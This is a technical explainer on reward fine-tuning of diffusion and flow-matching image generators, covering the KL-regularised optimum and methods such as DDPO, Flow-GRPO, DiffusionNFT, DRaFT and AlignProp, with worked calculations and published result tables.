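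One can find the best $p$ exactly. Put both terms under one sum and move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(p) = -\alpha \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}} .$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1. Let $Z = \sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}$ be its total, and define

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha} .$$

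Substituting this gives $J(p) = -\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*) + \alpha\log Z$. The last term does not depend on $p$, and the first is at most zero, with equality only when $p = p^*$. The optimum is therefore $p^*$, the reference distribution multiplied by $e^{r/\alpha}$ and rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose the base model, given some prompt, makes a well-centred picture with probability 0.1 and a badly cropped one with probability 0.9, and suppose the reward is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the factor for centred pictures is $e^{2} \approx 7.39$, so their new probability is

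$$\frac{0.1 \times 7.39}{0.1 \times 7.39 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.45 .$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ the factor is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, and the probability exceeds 0.999. A fivefold reduction in $\alpha$ therefore takes the model from cropping more than half its pictures to almost never cropping them.

The same arithmetic applies to the reward's mistakes. If the base model produces a defect once in a thousand images and the reward wrongly scores those images 1 point above all others, the defect appears in less than 1% of the output at $\alpha = 0.5$ but in about 96% at $\alpha = 0.1$. Lowering $\alpha$ amplifies the reward's correct and mistaken judgments by the same factor, so the quality of the reward limits how small $\alpha$ can safely be.

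Combining the formula with the Bradley-Terry model helps to choose $\alpha$. If the reward is a well-calibrated pairwise score, then $e^{r_A - r_B}$ equals the odds with which people prefer A to B. At $\alpha = 1$, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds by these human odds. If the reference model makes two styles equally often for a prompt and 73% of people prefer the first, the trained model uses the first style 73% of the time at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it uses that style more than 99.99% of the time, so the other 27% of people hardly ever see the style they prefer. If the two styles depict different groups of people, the model almost never depicts the less preferred group.

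Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, because the resulting factor also appears in $Z$ and cancels, so the arbitrary zero of pairwise scores doesn't matter here. But multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing $\alpha$ by 10. Interpreting a value of $\alpha$ therefore requires knowing the unit of the reward, and the same value has very different effects under PickScore's two conventions.

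Images with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies, so the objective alone doesn't require a loss of variety among equally good pictures. In theory, reward training only reweights images that the pretrained model can already produce, so an image with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero. An image that the reference model produces once in a million tries would reach only about 2% at $\alpha = 0.1$ and a reward advantage of 1.

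In practice nobody can compute the KL term directly, because a diffusion model generates images without being able to state how probable each one was. Methods substitute something measurable at each denoising step. For flow-matching models, one penalty that Xu, Gao and colleagues describe is the squared difference between the velocities of the trained model and the reference model at the same noisy image:

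$$L_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2 .$$

Developers then set its weight by trial. In their fine-tuning on selected samples, Kim and colleagues tried coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 and kept the one that improved the results most. Training usually stops well before the optimum, so the number of training steps also limits the drift from the base model. Two runs with the same $\alpha$ can therefore produce quite different models.

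## Training by generating images and scoring them

The formula for the best distribution $p^*$ doesn't provide a way to draw images from it, so a developer has to change the generator's weights to approximate it. The most widely applicable method is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates images, a reward function scores them, and a policy gradient update makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Unlike methods that pass the score's gradient back into the model, this update uses only the score's value, so the reward can be a program that counts the dogs in an image or a judge that writes out a grade.

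Making an image more likely requires knowing its current probability, which a diffusion model cannot compute. Black, Janner and colleagues (*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) and Fan, Watkins and colleagues (*DPOK*, 2023) independently avoided this problem by treating each denoising step as a separate decision, whose probability is easy to compute.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

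Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of states in which an agent chooses actions and collects rewards. Denoising fits this description as follows:

- The state is the prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the noisy image $x_t$.
- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$, which becomes part of the next state.
- The policy, meaning the rule for choosing actions, is the generator.
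- The reward is zero at every step except the last, which earns $r(x_0,c)$.

The standard diffusion sampler computes a mean $\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ from the predicted noise and adds fresh Gaussian noise $\sigma_t z$. Each action therefore comes from a Gaussian whose centre and spread the developer knows, and its log-probability is

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{const} .$$

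The probability of one whole path from noise to image is the probability of the starting noise multiplied by the probability of each step. Calculating the probability of the finished image would require adding up the probabilities of every path that leads to it, but training on paths avoids that sum.

### The policy gradient

Let $\tau = (x_T,\dots,x_0)$ stand for one path. The expected reward for a prompt is

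$$J(\theta) = \int p_\theta(\tau\mid c)\,r(x_0,c)\,d\tau .$$

Only $p_\theta$ depends on the weights. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, the derivative is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau\mid c)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big] .$$

The logarithm turns the product over steps into a sum, and the starting noise drops out because the weights do not affect it. One can estimate the expectation by generating some images, scoring them and averaging.

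Inserting the Gaussian makes the update easier to understand. The difference $x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta$ is the random noise $\sigma_t z$ that the sampler added, so

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = \frac{1}{\sigma_t}\,(\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta)^{\top}z .$$

Training moves the mean toward the noise sampled at that step, in proportion to the reward. If the noise led to a better picture, the mean will include part of it next time. But most of the noise is unrelated to the score, and it takes many images to average it out.

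Subtracting a baseline $b(c)$ from the rewards for a prompt $c$ reduces the scatter in the gradient estimates. Any $b(c)$ leaves the average gradient unchanged, because $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own samples. The difference, $A = r - b$, is called the advantage. If $b$ is the prompt's average reward, training makes above-average images more likely and below-average ones less likely.

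The formula holds only for images that the current weights produced, and after one update the weights are different. Generating images is expensive, so developers want several updates from each batch. They correct for the difference with the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)} ,$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ belongs to the weights that made the images. The correction becomes unreliable when the two models drift apart. A standard algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) therefore maximises a clipped version,

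$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A\big) .$$

Raising $\rho_t$ above $1+\delta$ for a good image ($A>0$), or lowering it below $1-\delta$ for a bad one, brings no further gain. Black and colleagues had to set $\delta = 0.0001$, far below the usual values in reinforcement learning, so a step stops contributing once its probability has moved by 0.01% in the desired direction.

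### DDPO and DPOK

Black and colleagues call their method denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO. In each round, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 256 images in 50 steps each, and the team used them to update the model four times. Generating 50,000 images and training on them took about four hours on a v4-64 pod of Google's TPU chips.

"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" uses some rewards that are hard to express in a prompt. Captions rarely mention file size, for example, so it is hard to prompt for an image that compresses well. When the model was rewarded for small JPEG files, it removed backgrounds and smoothed what remained. When it was rewarded for high scores from the LAION aesthetics predictor, it shifted from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings.

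A third kind of reward measured how well each image matched its prompt. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described the image in a sentence, and a text-similarity measure compared the description with the prompt. The training prompts combined 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. The base model never succeeded on some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on that prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing, because the model would have produced no successful images to reward. Its images for that prompt improved because it learned from the other prompts. The improvement also carried over to new animals, to everyday objects and to an activity outside the training set, taking an exam.

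Nearly all of these images became more cartoon-like, although nobody had asked for that style. Black and colleagues suspect that animals doing human things appear mostly in cartoons in the web data, or that LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily. They trained without a KL penalty and took their sample images from the last checkpoint before each model began to deteriorate. When they rewarded large file sizes, training for too long produced pure noise.

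DPOK adds the penalty. Fan and colleagues proved that the divergence between the two models' final images, which nobody can compute directly, is at most the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, because two models that behave alike at every step must also produce similar final images. Each step compares two Gaussians with the same spread, so the penalty is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right] .$$

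Training leaves out one term of the exact gradient to save time. That term accounts for how a change in the weights alters which noisy images the model later receives as input.

Fan and colleagues trained on ImageReward and report that the penalty helps limit the loss of image quality. Black and colleagues tried DDPO, without a penalty, on DPOK's four test prompts. After 20,000 scored images, its ImageReward and aesthetics scores were higher than those reported for DPOK. The two runs also differed in training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. For one prompt, "four wolves in the park", DDPO's aesthetics score began to fall within 25,000 images. Clearer evidence on the penalty came two years later from flow-matching models.

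### Flow-GRPO

Most newer generators use flow matching, and their usual sampler is deterministic once it has drawn the starting noise. The policy gradient learns from random deviations at each step, so it cannot work with this sampler, and the formulas above divide by zero because $\sigma_t = 0$. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding noise at each step in a way that leaves the distribution of images unchanged.

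They let time run from $t=1$ (noise) to $t=0$ (image), so a noisy image is $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ and the velocity $v$ is an estimate of $\epsilon - x_0$. Substituting one into the other shows that

$$\hat\epsilon = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$$

is the model's estimate of the noise in $x_t$. A step of length $h$ in the new sampler is

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta - h\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,z .$$

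The first two terms are the ordinary deterministic step. The third removes a little more of the estimated noise, and the fourth adds the same amount of fresh noise. For example, when $t=0.5$, $h=0.1$ and $\sigma_t=0.7$, the noise in the image has a variance of 0.25. The third term subtracts $0.049\epsilon$, which lowers the coefficient of $\epsilon$ from 0.5 to 0.451 and the variance to about 0.203. The fourth adds fresh noise with a variance of 0.049, which brings the total back to 0.252. This small error disappears as the steps get shorter.

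The sampler follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE) instead of an ordinary one (ODE). The added noise blurs the distribution of images, and the third term pulls samples back toward more probable images just enough to cancel the blurring. With 40 steps, the two samplers produce visually indistinguishable images. DanceGRPO, another method from 2025, makes the same conversion, according to *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025).

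Liu and colleagues set the noise level to $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$. This is infinite at $t=1$, so an implementation needs a finite value for the first step. With $a=0.1$, the images differ too little and the reward rises slowly. Learning gets faster as $a$ increases to about 0.7, the value they chose. Well above 1.0, the noise ruins the images and training fails.

Training then repeats the following steps:

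1. Take a prompt and generate a group of $G=24$ images with the stochastic sampler, keeping every intermediate noisy image.
2. Score the finished images.
3. Turn the scores into advantages by comparing each image with its group.
4. Compute the ratio $\rho_t$ for every step of every image, and update the weights with the clipped loss and a KL penalty.

The comparison in step 3 is the "group relative" part of GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which researchers developed for language models. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the baseline. GRPO saves that network's memory by using the group's own average:

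$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

Suppose a group has four images, with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, and the squared deviations are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09. Their average is 0.05, so the standard deviation is about 0.224. Dividing each reward's deviation from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. This calculation follows Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size, $G$. Some software divides by $G-1$ by default, which would give advantages of about −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16.

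Because of the division, the rewards 0.502, 0.504, 0.506 and 0.508 would give the same advantages as the four above. Differences that come only from reward model errors therefore affect training as strongly as real ones. If all images in a group score the same, their prompt provides no training signal.

The objective to maximise is

$$\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t^iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t^i,1-\delta,1+\delta)A_i\big) - \alpha\,\text{KL}_t^i\Big] ,$$

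with $\alpha$ as the weight of the penalty (Liu and colleagues write $\beta$). Each step is again a Gaussian, so the penalty has an exact formula:

$$\text{KL}_t = \frac{h}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_t}+\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}\right)^{2}\|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2 .$$

This is the squared velocity difference introduced earlier, with a weight that depends on the step.

Most of the compute goes into generating images. Liu and colleagues used 10 steps in training and 40 in normal use, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. The ten-step images have blurred details and shifted colours, but they are adequate for GRPO because it only compares images within a group. Using 5 steps brought no consistent further gain. They trained a LoRA on 24 A800 GPUs.

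The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the main reward was a softened version of the GenEval checker. If the prompt asks for three dogs, a picture with four scores $1 - 1/3$, or about 0.67, instead of 0. Training raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4o. The position score improved most, from 0.24 to 0.99, and the counting score rose from 0.50 to 0.95. A separate test is needed to tell whether the model gained a new ability or uses an old one more reliably. The gain extended beyond the training prompts. On 20 kinds of object that Liu and colleagues had left out of training, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. Training covered only two to four objects, yet the model's success rate with five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48.

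They repeated the training with two other rewards, PickScore and whether words on signs were spelled correctly, each with and without the KL penalty. DeQA, shown in the table, is a model that rates images for distortions and damaged texture. They computed the DeQA and ImageReward scores on a separate set of varied prompts.

| Reward in training | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
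|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | GenEval 0.63, spelling 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Spelling | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Spelling | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

For the two rule-based rewards, the penalty barely reduces task performance and prevents most of the damage elsewhere. With PickScore, the penalty hardly changes the quality scores, but without it the model converged on a single style and different noise seeds gave nearly identical pictures, a loss of variety that the table doesn't measure.

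Black and colleagues cited work on language models suggesting that a KL penalty may be no more effective than stopping training early. Liu and colleagues disagree, and their learning curves support them. The model trained with the penalty took longer to reach the same reward as the unpenalised one, but it kept its image quality. Stopping the unpenalised run early would have given a lower reward.

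### Which step deserves the credit

Flow-GRPO gives every step in generating an image the same advantage. If an early step put the dog in the right place and a late one smeared its fur, a high score for the finished image makes both more likely. *DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores each step separately.

Their method uses the deterministic sampler as a forecast. From any noisy image $x_t$, that sampler leads to exactly one finished picture, and the score of this picture, $R_t$, serves as the value of $x_t$. The reward for the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ is the gain

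$$\Delta R_t = R_{t-1} - R_t .$$

Suppose the finished image would score 0.50 if generated from $x_5$, 0.62 from $x_4$, and 0.55 from $x_3$. The step from $x_5$ to $x_4$ then has a gain of 0.12, and the step from $x_4$ to $x_3$ has a gain of −0.07. Deng and colleagues compare each gain with those of the other images in the group at the same step. Over a whole path, the gains add up to the final score minus the score that the starting noise would have reached without any random nudges.

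The gains also revealed a fault in the sampler. With Flow-GRPO's noise setting of 0.7, nearly every path lost value at one of the last steps because the model couldn't remove the added noise in the remaining steps. When every image in a group gets worse, the group contains no good example to learn from. Deng and colleagues therefore adjust the noise for each step, raising it while gains and losses are about equally common and lowering it otherwise.

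DenseGRPO scored higher than Flow-GRPO on GenEval (0.97 against 0.95), spelling (0.95 against 0.92) and PickScore (24.64 against 23.31). But its DeQA score was lower on all three tasks, most clearly on GenEval (3.83 against 4.01).

The forecasts have to be good, and good forecasts take a lot of compute. For a ten-step path, fully denoising every noisy image takes 55 extra denoising steps and ten more calls to the reward model. Twenty training steps took 19 GPU hours this way. A one-step forecast cut this to 11 hours but gave worse results than plain Flow-GRPO, probably because reward models don't score blurry images reliably. A two-step forecast took 13 hours. For equal training time, the full forecast still did best.

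### Training on finished images only

DiffusionNFT, a 2025 method that Xu, Gao and colleagues describe in their report on Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, avoids the separate steps by keeping only the finished images and their scores. It adds new noise to each image, as in pretraining, and trains the model to predict the velocity with a loss that depends on the score.

The method first converts the group advantage $A$ into a number between 0 and 1:

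$$r = \frac{\text{clip}(A,-A_{\max},A_{\max})}{2A_{\max}} + 0.5 .$$

With $A_{\max}=5$, for instance, the four advantages from the worked group become about 0.37, 0.46, 0.54 and 0.63. The method then forms two velocities from the current model $v_\theta$ and the model that generated the images, $v_{\text{old}}$:

$$v^+ = \beta v_\theta + (1-\beta)v_{\text{old}}, \qquad v^- = (1+\beta)v_{\text{old}} - \beta v_\theta .$$

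The positive velocity $v^+$ lies on the line from the old prediction toward the new one, and the negative velocity $v^-$ lies equally far in the opposite direction. With $v = \epsilon - x_0$ as the true velocity for the noised image, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|v^+-v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v^--v\|^2\big] .$$

For a high-scoring image, the first term dominates and draws $v_\theta$ toward the velocity that leads to this image. For a low-scoring one, the second term dominates and fits the mirrored prediction to the image, which pushes the real prediction away from that image.

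Expanding the squares makes this exact. Let $d = v - v_{\text{old}}$ be the old model's error and $u = v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}$ the change in the prediction. The loss inside the expectation becomes

$$\beta^2\|u\|^2 - 2\beta(2r-1)\,u\cdot d + \|d\|^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $u = (2r-1)\,d/\beta$. An average image has $r=0.5$ and asks for no change. The best possible image has $r=1$ and asks for a move of $d/\beta$ toward it, and the worst asks for an equal move away. A smaller $\beta$ therefore means larger moves. In training, many images contribute to the prediction at similar noisy states, and the model learns the average of what they ask for. The squared velocity difference from the reference model serves as the KL penalty.

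This procedure doesn't require calculating any probabilities, so it can use the fast deterministic sampler to generate images and doesn't need to store intermediate ones. It also doesn't need to work out how much each sampling step contributed to an image's score.

### The loss, the likelihood and the sampler

Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell from their results which difference matters. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) varied three parts separately on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

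The loss was either GRPO or one of three simpler policy gradients without clipping. The simplest, EPG, subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The other two, PEPG and PAR, add a penalty for moving far from the previous version of the model.

The likelihood estimate came either from the Gaussian steps, as in Flow-GRPO, or from the pretraining loss. The second option relies on a known result, that a weighted denoising error bounds the log-probability of an image:

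$$\log p_\theta(x_0) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[w(t)\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-v\|^2\big] + \text{const} .$$

Under the evidence lower bound (ELBO), an image counts as more probable if the model is better at removing noise from it. The third part was the sampler, which could be stochastic or deterministic. The Gaussian steps require a stochastic sampler, while the ELBO works with either.

| Loss | Likelihood from | Sampler | GenEval | ImageReward |
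|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPG | Gaussian steps | Stochastic | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| EPG, with guidance | Gaussian steps | Stochastic | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| EPG | ELBO | Stochastic | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| EPG | ELBO | Deterministic | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| PEPG | ELBO | Stochastic | 0.96 | 1.35 |
| PEPG | ELBO | Deterministic | 0.96 | 1.26 |
| PAR | ELBO | Stochastic | 0.94 | 1.16 |
| PAR | ELBO | Deterministic | 0.96 | 1.35 |
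| GRPO | ELBO | Deterministic | 0.94 | 1.03 |

The loss makes little difference to the final GenEval score, and a developer can apparently do without clipping, whose range is hard to tune. Training time varies more. The ELBO with the stochastic sampler reached a score of 0.95 about 1.24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, and the ELBO with the deterministic sampler reached it 4.68 times as fast. The fastest version took under 90 H100 GPU hours, which implies roughly 400 for Flow-GRPO.

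Choi and colleagues conclude that the likelihood estimate matters most, and their results support this with qualifications. Training with the ELBO reached the target after far fewer prompts, but with the stochastic sampler it needed about 40 steps per image, which offset most of that gain. Flow-GRPO can learn from rough 10-step images because it only ranks them, but a method that trains on the finished image itself would presumably learn the blur as well. Much of the ELBO's practical advantage therefore comes from permitting the deterministic sampler, which makes clean images in 10 steps.

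In the estimate, weighting the error by $(1-t)/t$, which theory suggests, worked worse than equal weights or weights that adapt to the size of the error. One random noise level per image worked as well as many.

In 2023, Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression, which fine-tunes the model on its own images and gives high-scoring ones more weight in the denoising loss. Reward-weighted regression did worse on every reward they compared, which they attributed to the denoising loss only roughly approximating the likelihood. That explanation now looks incomplete, since Choi and colleagues use the same approximation successfully. One difference is that reward-weighted regression never gives an image a negative weight, so the model imitates good images without learning to avoid bad ones.

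### Guidance during training

Choi and colleagues trained without classifier-free guidance, which halves the number of network evaluations per image. This may account for part of their speed advantage over Flow-GRPO, since most other methods keep guidance. Both started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which scores 0.63 on GenEval with guidance but only 0.24 without it, so the reported improvement is from 0.24 to 0.95 for Choi and colleagues and from 0.63 to 0.95 for Flow-GRPO.

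When Black and colleagues used reward-weighted regression to fine-tune only the prompted prediction but sampled with guidance, the images got worse after the first round, presumably because the guidance strength no longer suited the changed model. They fixed this by training the guided prediction as a whole.

Luo (2026), in *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching*, identifies a further problem in methods that train on re-noised images, including DiffusionNFT. In the ordinary policy gradient, subtracting the average reward is harmless because the extra term averages to zero. In these methods the extra term is proportional to

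$$b(c)\,(v_\theta - v_q) ,$$

where $v_q$ is the average velocity of the images in the batch. It vanishes only if the model's own velocity matches those images. Guided sampling produces images that the unguided velocity would not, and so do old batches and other generators. The baseline then pushes the model in a direction that has nothing to do with the reward.

Luo's remedy, iTDM, trains an auxiliary network to estimate $v_q$ and measures each image's velocity against that estimate, so the extra term averages to zero again if the estimate is accurate. With guided samples, the plain version of these methods soon stagnated or got worse, while iTDM kept improving. On GenEval2, a harder benchmark, iTDM reached 0.87 and learned nearly three times as fast as DiffusionNFT, but it requires training the auxiliary network alongside the generator.

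## Training by passing the score's gradient back to the model

A policy gradient method uses only one number per image, the score. The LAION aesthetics predictor, CLIP similarity, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 all score images with neural networks, so a developer can also compute the derivative of the score with respect to the image. This derivative, called the reward gradient, has an entry for every colour value of every pixel, or 786,432 entries for a 512 by 512 image. Each entry shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the score. A developer can pass this gradient back through the sampler to adjust the generator's weights. Training then needs far fewer images, but the generator also starts exploiting the reward's errors sooner.

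### The sampling chain as one function

With a deterministic sampler, the prompt $c$, the starting noise $x_T$ and the weights $\theta$ completely determine the finished image $x_0$. The whole chain of denoising steps is then an ordinary function, and training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0(\theta,c,x_T),\,c)\big] .$$

Each step has the form $x_{t-1} = a_t x_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$, where the noise schedule fixes the numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$. The weights influence $x_{t-1}$ through the noise prediction made in this step, and also through $x_t$, which earlier steps produced with the same weights. The chain rule adds the two effects:

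$$\frac{dx_{t-1}}{d\theta} = b_t\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial\theta} + \Big(a_t I + b_t\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta}{\partial x_t}\Big)\frac{dx_t}{d\theta} .$$

Backpropagation starts with the reward gradient at the finished image and carries it back through the decoder, if the model works on latents, and then through the denoising steps one at a time.

The matrix in large brackets can make the gradient explode, because the gradient reaching an early step has been multiplied by one such matrix for every later step. If each matrix stretched it by a factor of 1.2, ten steps would enlarge it about sixfold and fifty steps about 9,000-fold. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, measured the gradients in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that they explode as the chain gets longer. Clipping large gradients only partly helped.

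### Fitting the chain into memory

Computing the derivative requires the network's intermediate results, called activations, for every step on the way back. Prabhudesai and colleagues, whose AlignProp method trains through the full chain, calculated that a chain of 50 steps would need about 1 TB of GPU memory, since ordinary training of Stable Diffusion on one image takes about 20 GB.

Training a LoRA instead of the original weights halved the memory needed to about 500 GB, or 10 GB for each of the 50 steps. The larger saving came from gradient checkpointing, which discards most activations and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them. In the version that Clark and colleagues describe, the program keeps only the noisy latent that enters each step. A Stable Diffusion latent has 16,384 numbers, so storing fifty of them takes almost no memory. During the backward pass, the program reruns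 one step at a time, uses that step's activations and then deletes them.

With both measures, AlignProp needs about 15 GB of memory, so it fits on a single GPU. The recomputation roughly doubles the processing per training step. Prabhudesai and colleagues also tried a reversible sampler called EDICT to save memory, but it ran at half the speed of checkpointing and ended with a lower reward.

### How many steps to follow

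The earliest of these methods for preference rewards, ReFL, avoids the long chain altogether. Xu and colleagues introduced it together with ImageReward. It runs the sampler without recording anything, stops at a random point between steps 30 and 40 of 40, and computes a single step with gradients. From there it jumps straight to the predicted clean image,

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} ,$$

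and scores that. The range comes from an experiment in which they scored such predictions all along the chain. Before step 15 every prediction scored low, and only after step 30 could ImageReward reliably tell good images from bad ones. ReFL also mixes in the pretraining loss to slow overfitting.

DRaFT, the method of Clark and colleagues, generates the image in 50 steps and passes the gradient back through the last $K$. With the aesthetics predictor as the reward, results got worse beyond $K=10$, and $K=1$ was the most compute-efficient. Xu and colleagues had reported that training on the last step alone was very unstable, but DRaFT with $K=1$ does this and slightly outperformed ReFL. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. A variant, DRaFT-LV, makes several copies of the finished image, adds a little new noise to each, denoises each in one step, and sums the gradients. With two copies,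 it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT with $K=1$ and used about 10% more compute.

Training on the last sampling step changes more than an image's fine details, because every step uses the same weights. When Clark and colleagues turned off the trained LoRA during either the early or the late part of sampling, the images lost some of the changes that training had produced.

AlignProp was meant to backpropagate through the whole chain, but this made the model collapse within two epochs and draw the same image for every prompt. A fixed, small $K$ avoids the collapse but ignores how early steps affect the result. Prabhudesai and colleagues instead draw $K$ at random between 0 and 50 for each update. The last step then contributes to almost every update and the first to about one in fifty. They do not correct for these unequal odds, so the average update still differs from the full gradient.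 It gives the least weight to the early steps, whose gradients have passed through the most matrices, which probably explains part of the method's stability.

### What AlignProp achieved

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared AlignProp with DDPO and reward-weighted regression. All three started from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained for 100 epochs. The table gives the average reward on the training prompts and on new ones.

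| Reward and prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Reward-weighted regression | DDPO | AlignProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics, training animals | 5.73 | 6.21 | 7.18 | 8.94 |
| Aesthetics, new animals | 5.64 | 6.04 | 6.82 | 8.71 |
| HPS v2, training prompts | 2.74 | 2.81 | 2.87 | 3.30 |
| HPS v2, new prompts | 2.86 | 2.91 | 2.93 | 3.32 |

On four A100 GPUs, AlignProp reached an HPS v2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raised the aesthetics score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO.

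A higher reward does not guarantee a better picture, so Prabhudesai and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare images from models trained on HPS v2. They collected 500 responses for each question.

| AlignProp against | Preferred for image quality | Preferred for match to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 79.2% | 65.6% |
| ReFL | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| DDPO | 82.4% | 63.6% |

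AlignProp's lead over DDPO is about as large as its lead over the untrained model because DDPO barely changed the HPS v2 score in 100 epochs. This is evidence that training with the score's gradient is faster, but it doesn't show which method would make better pictures after a long run.

Other groups dispute that long chains are worth the extra training time. With HPS v2 as the reward, AlignProp's random $K$ reached 3.30, against 2.91 for $K=1$ and 3.14 for $K=10$. Those runs had equal numbers of epochs, but an epoch takes longer with a long chain. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024) instead gave every method two hours on four A100s in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, and AlignProp came last on all seven rewards. It scored 34.0 on HPS v2.1, compared with 39.4 for the better version of ReFL and 39.0 for DRaFT-LV. They measured only the reward each model had trained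 on, so a model that exploited the reward would also have done well.

The same experiment shows what short chains miss. One of the rewards was mirror symmetry, which depends on the layout that the early steps fix. ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp all ended with an asymmetry above 0.72. DRTune, the method Wu and colleagues propose, reached 0.055. It treats the noisy image entering the network as a constant:

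$$x_{t-1} = a_t x_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(\text{constant copy of }x_t,\,t,\,c) .$$

The matrix from the chain rule reduces to the number $a_t$, so the gradient no longer explodes. The program can then train five steps spread over the whole chain without backpropagating through the network at the steps between them. The resulting gradient is approximate because it ignores how the network's output depends on its input. With the same technique, AlignProp needed about half as many iterations to reach a similar reward.

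For newer models, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, run the sampler without gradients, store its states, and then recompute a few chosen steps with gradients. The reward is still computed on the finished image, and the gradient passes through at most one matrix. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, their best variant raised HPS v2.1 from 0.288 to 0.400, but ReFL, the simplest method, reached 0.387. Evidence from video generators also suggests that a few steps are enough. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), going from one step to four raised the overall score from 53.16 to 55.38 and memory use from 56 to 75 GB. The fourth step added only 0.33 to the score, which is close to the variation between runs.

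Truncation delays collapse but does not prevent it. DRaFT with one step also produced very similar high-scoring images when trained too long. Clark and colleagues tried a KL penalty and early stopping, but got the best results by multiplying the finished LoRA by a number below 1. This moves the model partway back to the base model and requires no retraining.

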